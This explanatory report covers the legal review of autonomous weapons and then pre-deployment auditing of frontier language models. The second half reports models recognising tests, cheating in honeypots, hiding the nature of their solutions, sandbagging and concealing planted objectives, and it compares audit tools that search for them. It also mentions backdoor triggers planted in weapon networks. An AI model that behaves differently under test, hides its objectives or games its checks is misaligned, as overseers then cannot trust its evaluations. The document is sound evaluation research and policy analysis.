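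### Britain and the Red Cross

In Britain, military lawyers conduct Article 36 reviews, advising at several stages as the armed forces develop or buy a weapon. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to provide for this. But it says complete transparency about how every system works is neither desirable nor practicable. The understanding it requires depends on a person's job, as in the American directive, so an operator needs to know when the drone is likely to fail and an engineer needs to know how its developers trained it.

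The ICRC wants stricter rules, and since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of use, and a person able to intervene in time. In a working paper for UN talks, ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

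The ICRC's position is stricter about which weapons states may use than about how engineers must explain them. It requires people to be able to predict and explain a weapon's effects. An army might meet that standard with a well-tested network that it can't interpret, if it used the network only against tanks in an empty desert, but could fail it with simple, readable software that searched a whole city for targets.

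The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. This is a serious problem for a drone that searches a large area for hours, but much less of one for an automatic gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles.

### Can a commander foresee enough?

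Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, argued in 2013 that a weapon with a limited ability to tell soldiers from civilians could still be lawful in places without civilians, such as a remote desert or the open sea. On this view, the commander makes the effects foreseeable by choosing the setting and remains responsible for that choice. The arithmetic for the tank-hunting drone supports this argument, because halving the number of civilian vehicles the drone meets halves the expected number of wrong strikes, even if the network gets no better.

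The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave an extreme version of such a prediction when he described a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The prediction is clear, but the attack is lawful only if the commander has good reason to think there are no civilians in the area, or so few that the harm to them would not be excessive.

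Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees. He thinks the law requires a weapon's choices to be fully predictable and explainable in advance, and argues that nobody can do this for weapons that use machine learning, because they respond to countless features of their surroundings and can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. As evidence of unforeseen behaviour, he cites a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which simulated hide-and-seek players learned to exploit quirks of the simulator.

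This goes beyond what the law requires. Under the Protocol, commanders must do everything feasible to verify targets, but they don't have to predict every choice a weapon makes, which they couldn't do for a soldier either. The hide-and-seek players also surprised the researchers during training, when researchers can observe such behaviour before anyone uses the system.

A stronger version of the argument starts from proportionality, which depends on the harm a commander expects. If she knows that a drone wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000, she can estimate the harm and decide whether to accept it. But she has no sound basis for an estimate if the drone will be working in conditions where nobody has measured its errors. She then can't make the judgement the law requires, however well the drone has performed on average elsewhere.

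A Russian drone attack in July 2026 shows how much a legal review has to predict. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, operators programmed a drone with experimental AI to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It flew without a link to any operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 applied even while the drone was in development.

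On this account, the drone killed the civilians because it hit a building on the way, not because it mistook them for a target. Reviewers who measured only how well it recognised propane tanks would have missed this danger, but test flights among buildings might have revealed it. The ICRC's proposed limit would have ruled out the attack anyway, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature.

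Castellanos-Jankiewicz also points out that when jamming cuts off a drone, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. This makes it harder to hold anyone responsible and deprives reviewers of evidence. Waymo can count its cars' crashes and compare them with those of human drivers, but an army whose drones destroy themselves while out of contact may never learn how often they chose the wrong target. Its estimate of that error rate may therefore not improve even after years of use.

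Prosecutors also cannot easily make up for a weak review. International criminal law generally requires intent, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks commanders are unlikely to face prosecution if a weapon kills in a way they could not foresee. This gives states a reason to establish how predictable a weapon is before they issue it.

Some objections to autonomous weapons don't depend on how predictable the weapons are. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is a moral problem that better technology cannot fix. Someone who holds this view would object even to a drone that never made a mistake and that engineers fully understood.

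### Operating limits and circuits

Neither side's legal argument requires a circuit-level account of the network. A commander needs to know the conditions in which the weapon works, how often it fails in them, and what it does when those conditions change. She could not work out the error rate from a diagram of the units that recognise a tank.

Even readable software can fail in this way. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The Patriot classified targets by written rules. British investigators found that its criteria for identifying anti-radar missiles were too broad, and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. Being able to read the rules helped explain the accident and suggest a repair. To prevent it, someone would have had to consider beforehand what the battery would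 do when a friendly aircraft with no signal flew towards it.

Knowledge of internals could still help reviewers find the limits of a weapon that uses machine learning. If researchers discovered that the tank-hunting network relied heavily on engine heat, the reviewers would know to test it on buses with hot engines. They might also discover that reliance by altering the heat in test images and watching the output. In both cases, they would base the limit they gave the commander on the tests.

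A supplier could also sabotage the network by planting a hidden trigger that makes it ignore tanks painted with a certain pattern, or attack vehicles that carry it. Because no validated method can rule out such a trigger in a large network, the army has to control who trains the network and on what data. It can also add safeguards that the network can't override, such as a timer that disables the weapon and a boundary it must not cross. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the timer will still work but the boundary may not. These safeguards limit where and for how long a sabotaged drone can do harm, though it could still attack a bus inside the permitted area.

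### The UN talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). ThePrint reported that a draft experts discussed in early 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, recorded a complaint that the draft lacked language on predictability, reliability and traceability. A reviewer could test a weapon for those properties, whereas two states could easily disagree about what control is appropriate in a given context.

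The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that a large majority favoured binding rules. But every decision required consensus. The United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, according to NPR. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

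Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said this work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which weapons states can regulate instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be binding, and Løvold notes that either Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules. Article 36 and the ordinary laws of war still apply to these weapons, so NPR's conclusion that they will remain unregulated for at least two years is true only in the sense that no rules written specifically for them will be in force.

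### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed military AI in Shenzhen that same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after returning from the meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

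*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Its wording could permit a great deal. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons as having no human control at any point in their operation and being impossible to stop once started. That definition would exclude any drone that an operator can recall. The word "involved" is even looser. People were involved in the Zaporizhzhia attack because they chose the target and launched the drone, but they could not see where it was going or stop it.

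## Do the most capable language models need internal examination before deployment?

Developers decide whether to release leading language models mainly by testing them. These tests are weaker evidence than tests of a tank-hunting drone, because reviewers can list the drone's intended targets but can't list everything a language model might be asked to do, from repairing a company's software to advising a patient. The models' tasks are also open-ended and can take many hours, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

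### Tasks that take thirty hours

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before release. The formalisation took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for the one Anthropic published in September. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

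A proof checker can verify a proof, but most long tasks have no such check, and small risks add up over thousands of actions. For example, an agent might take 5,000 actions to finish a task, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, such as deleting the wrong files. The chance of at least one harmful action would then be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

Testers therefore have to count whole tasks. By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a harmful action would show that no more than about 1 per cent of similar tasks include one. At 30 hours each, those tasks would take 9,000 hours, which 30 copies of the model could finish in under two weeks. To show that no more than about one task in a million includes a harmful action, testers would need 3 million tasks, which would take 1,000 copies about ten years.

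Someone also has to judge whether the model cheated on each task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes at first mistaking several reports of cheating for bugs in the grading software while testing the model. On closer inspection, the model had described its solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code, which concealed what the solutions did.

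*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports that models almost never scheme (secretly work against their developers' wishes) in realistic settings, but that adding one snippet to the prompt or changing one tool can make scheming much more common. An agent that works for 30 hours will encounter many combinations of prompts and tools that nobody tested.

A model's internal computation is also hard to study over long tasks. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token, which is a word or part of one. Barez and colleagues note that researchers still struggle to summarise the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens. A 30-hour task can involve millions of tokens.

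### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions it. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models. The model's internal representations also largely distinguished tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

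A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic now also looks for this awareness in the model's activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readouts connect the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice it made.

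| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures measure apparent influence on a choice, so they aren't comparable with the 13 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, which was a count of remarks. They also don't show the direction of that influence. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, or it might comply with a harmful request because nobody seems likely to get hurt. cheema's main complaint is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much to discount the other results.

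There is also no independent way to confirm the readouts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that developers use interpretability tools in system cards on questions where nobody knows the right answer, and usually hedge the results for this reason.

### Turning the awareness down

Developers can use a technique called steering to measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour. They find a direction for test awareness in the model's activations, as in the sleeper-agent probe. Then they push the activations away from that direction during a test and see whether the model behaves differently.

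Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described at launch as its most capable model to date. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the system card, suppressing the model's awareness of tests and monitoring made it cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The ordinary tests therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer against misuse than it was.

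Steering could also have made the model behave worse simply by disturbing it. A good control is to push the activations equally far in random directions and see whether cooperation with misuse rises by as much. Even with that control, researchers can't be sure that they have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested. But steering is still one of the most practical uses of white-box access, because researchers only need to find a direction that reduces this awareness and don't have to understand the circuit that recognises tests.

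Testers with black-box access can try the opposite and tell the model that it is in a test. peralice put Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. After peralice added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

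This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome, although Fable 5.1 received the same hint. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes models that respond to tests strategically from models that have merely overfitted to features of tests, and notes that the two look the same from inside the evaluation. Either way, the result suggests that a low cheating rate in an obvious test may not carry over to real work. Adding a line can only make a model more certain that it is being tested. To learn what it does when it is certain that it isn't being tested, testers need steering or a test that it can't distinguish from real use.

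### Four teams and a hidden objective

If a model's awareness of being tested makes its good behaviour less convincing, auditors have more reason to look for bad objectives directly. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors can do this. One team plants a problem in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

In the best-known game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and then to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams of auditors found it. Those three had the model's weights and its training data. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts, such as making the model write the user's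 next message. The fourth team had only black-box access and failed.

This is weaker evidence for examining internals than it looks. The successful teams also had the training data, so we can't tell from the game which kind of access made the difference. There was also only one black-box team. If all four teams had been equally likely to fail, the chance that the single failure was that team's would still have been 1 in 4.

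A later game tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The auditors could not identify them with black-box access alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that several other techniques, including sparse autoencoders and probes, showed promise, but the researchers tried these only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Researchers who know the answers can adjust a method until it produces them. The game also had only one team of auditors and ten models, too few to estimate how often any method would succeed.

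### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with the shortage of auditors by using an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times with no memory of the answer from earlier runs. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The training data were either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the copies not to confess. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, data type and method, 56 in total.

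The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its secret. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Every agent could chat with the model, and most also had one other tool.

| Additional tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
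| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box. White-box tools helped most on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it by more than 3 percentage points on the models with stronger concealment. Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

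Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, an easy model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. They revealed features about governance and criticism of government, and the agent's successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

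The black-box tools don't need the model's weights, but they do need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. They involve writing the start of the model's answer or removing the chat format, which a public service may not allow. An auditor limited to the public interface could therefore do worse than these figures suggest. Another method for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, counts as black-box but uses the probabilities the models assign to words, which many services don't reveal.

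These success rates also give an idea of what a clean audit is worth. Suppose an auditor begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour, and can recognise and dismiss every wrong guess. If the audit would find such a behaviour 58 per cent of the time, a clean result reduces the suspicion to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 per cent

For the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and a clean result would lower the suspicion only to about 8 per cent. A developer doesn't know which group its model resembles.

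The agent was a fairly small model by late-2026 standards, and it never used the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A stronger model might make better use of every tool. The hidden behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted them with narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clear traces.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

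Karvonen and colleagues studied surprising behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave models tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for surprising answers and find out what caused them. For example, the language model Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, answering that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the misreading.

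Each experiment became a test question about whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues put these questions to another AI agent, sometimes giving it a tool that reads the model's activations. They tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than they were when it only read the conversation. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 was left running overnight to find better ways of using the tools. Barez and colleagues cite this finding when they say that activation oracles and similar tools do not clearly help agents that explain models.

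The same tools had helped in some earlier games, probably because a planted secret stands out. If a model has learned to conceal a word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, but the cause of an ordinary error is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs typically contained both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The output of natural-language autoencoders included an explicit connection for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that affected behaviour.

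The experiment was a fair test of reading activations, but not of all methods of studying a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues barred the agents from steering or activation patching, since either would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. Anyone could also answer their questions without looking inside the model, by editing the prompt and running the model again. A complete investigation cost $1 to $2. The tools would be more valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether unspoken awareness of a test caused a refusal, but their failure on the easier questions is a reason to trust them less on these harder ones.

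### The argument over detecting deception

Researchers were already debating this before most of these results appeared. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for much more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want to hear, but faking the computation behind those answers should be much harder.

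Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to accept that argument but explained in May 2025 why he had changed his mind. He thinks interpretability also can't meet the standard that the argument sets for behavioural tests. Researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model can't tell whether they have missed it, and their tools introduce errors. Nanda doubts that any current approach could make people highly confident that a superintelligent system wasn't deceiving them. He still wants to use interpretability as one imperfect check among several, alongside black-box methods such as asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies.

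Combining checks works best if they fail on different models. If two checks each miss 40 per cent of deceptive models and their misses are independent, only 16 per cent get past both. Results from Sheshadri and colleagues are mixed on this point. On models trained on documents with the stronger concealment, the best black-box tool still succeeded in 82.6 per cent of audits. But on models trained on demonstrations with the same concealment, no black-box or white-box tool improved on plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

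Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, he argues that a suspicious reading from a probe is unlikely to persuade a company to withdraw a valuable model. He expects that people will want to see the model do something bad that they can understand. Greenblatt thinks internal methods are useful mainly for finding an input that triggers such behaviour, or for helping people interpret behaviour they have already seen.

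One recent decision fits this view. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are evidence about behaviour, had made it less certain. But Greenblatt may be too pessimistic about the long run. Patients agree to surgery based on scans they can't read because doctors know how often those scans are right. Decision-makers might also trust a deception detector with a similar record, but no detector has one yet.

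In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubts that researchers should be looking for detailed mechanisms at all. He argues that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and that nobody should expect to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can follow. A summary would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks prefers to work from the top down, finding patterns across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthening or weakening them.

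Anthropic's steering experiments are close to what Hendrycks recommends, and they produced some of the more useful results from inside a leading model. Honesty steering failed in *AuditBench*, so his approach isn't reliable either, and it still requires white-box access. He and Amodei disagree about how much researchers can understand, but neither position would justify limiting auditors to chatting with the model.

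The evidence since 2025 mostly supports the sceptics' view of current tools, though it doesn't rule out the better tools Amodei hopes for. Nanda has continued to work on such tools and co-wrote a 2026 paper on improving activation oracles. Amodei's proposals for regulation now rely on other measures, as described below.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

None of these disputes prevents a buyer from comparing how models behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

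| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A company choosing an agent to work on its software can use these results without knowing why the models differ. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for a few odd scenarios to explain. The gaps among the first three models are less certain. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, so Fable's result could come from a single weakness or from occasional cheating in many situations. Rates also depend on which scenarios are used. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on peralice's benchmark.

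Evaluation awareness makes the low scores harder to interpret than the high ones. A model that cheats in most tests has a problem whether or not it recognises them. In peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the line about testing. If it recognised all of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, and the effect was as strong there, its rate in real use would be about 20 per cent instead of 4. That is a worst case based on one small experiment. GPT-6.2 Astra might have a similar problem. Gray Swan could find out by running the scenarios again with a line saying they are tests. If a model's rate hardly changed, its original score would be easier to trust.

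### What rules and proposals ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring internal access. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for giving evaluators adequate access, which can include activations and versions with few safeguards. It doesn't call for an explanation of the computation behind a behaviour. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get much less access in practice.

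In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would place evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures depends on anyone understanding a model's weights and activations, though evaluators inside a company could examine them if the law entitled them to, and the waiting period would give them time.

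The White House has moved faster but asked for less. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. In auditing, "internal controls" usually means a company's own procedures, such as rules on who must approve a release, so an auditor could check them without examining a model's internals.

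In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) says it now requires itself to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. *AI Safety at the Frontier* observes that audits for hidden behaviour are becoming an essential part of safety cases. A safety case that relies on an audit having found no hidden behaviour should therefore state how often the same audit finds behaviour that researchers have planted, including in models trained to conceal it.

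Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that will write and run code inside other companies. In its safety case, the developer might claim that the agent rarely cheats, which tests like Gray Swan's can support. It might also claim that the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. To support this second claim, the developer should examine the model's internals before release by steering against evaluation awareness and reporting what changes, even though nobody fully understands the model.

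No current method can establish that the agent has no hidden objective. The developer should still audit the model for one, since an audit may find something and costs little compared with training. If the audit finds nothing, the developer has to assume in the safety case that a hidden objective could exist, and show that the agent's permissions would prevent it from causing serious harm.
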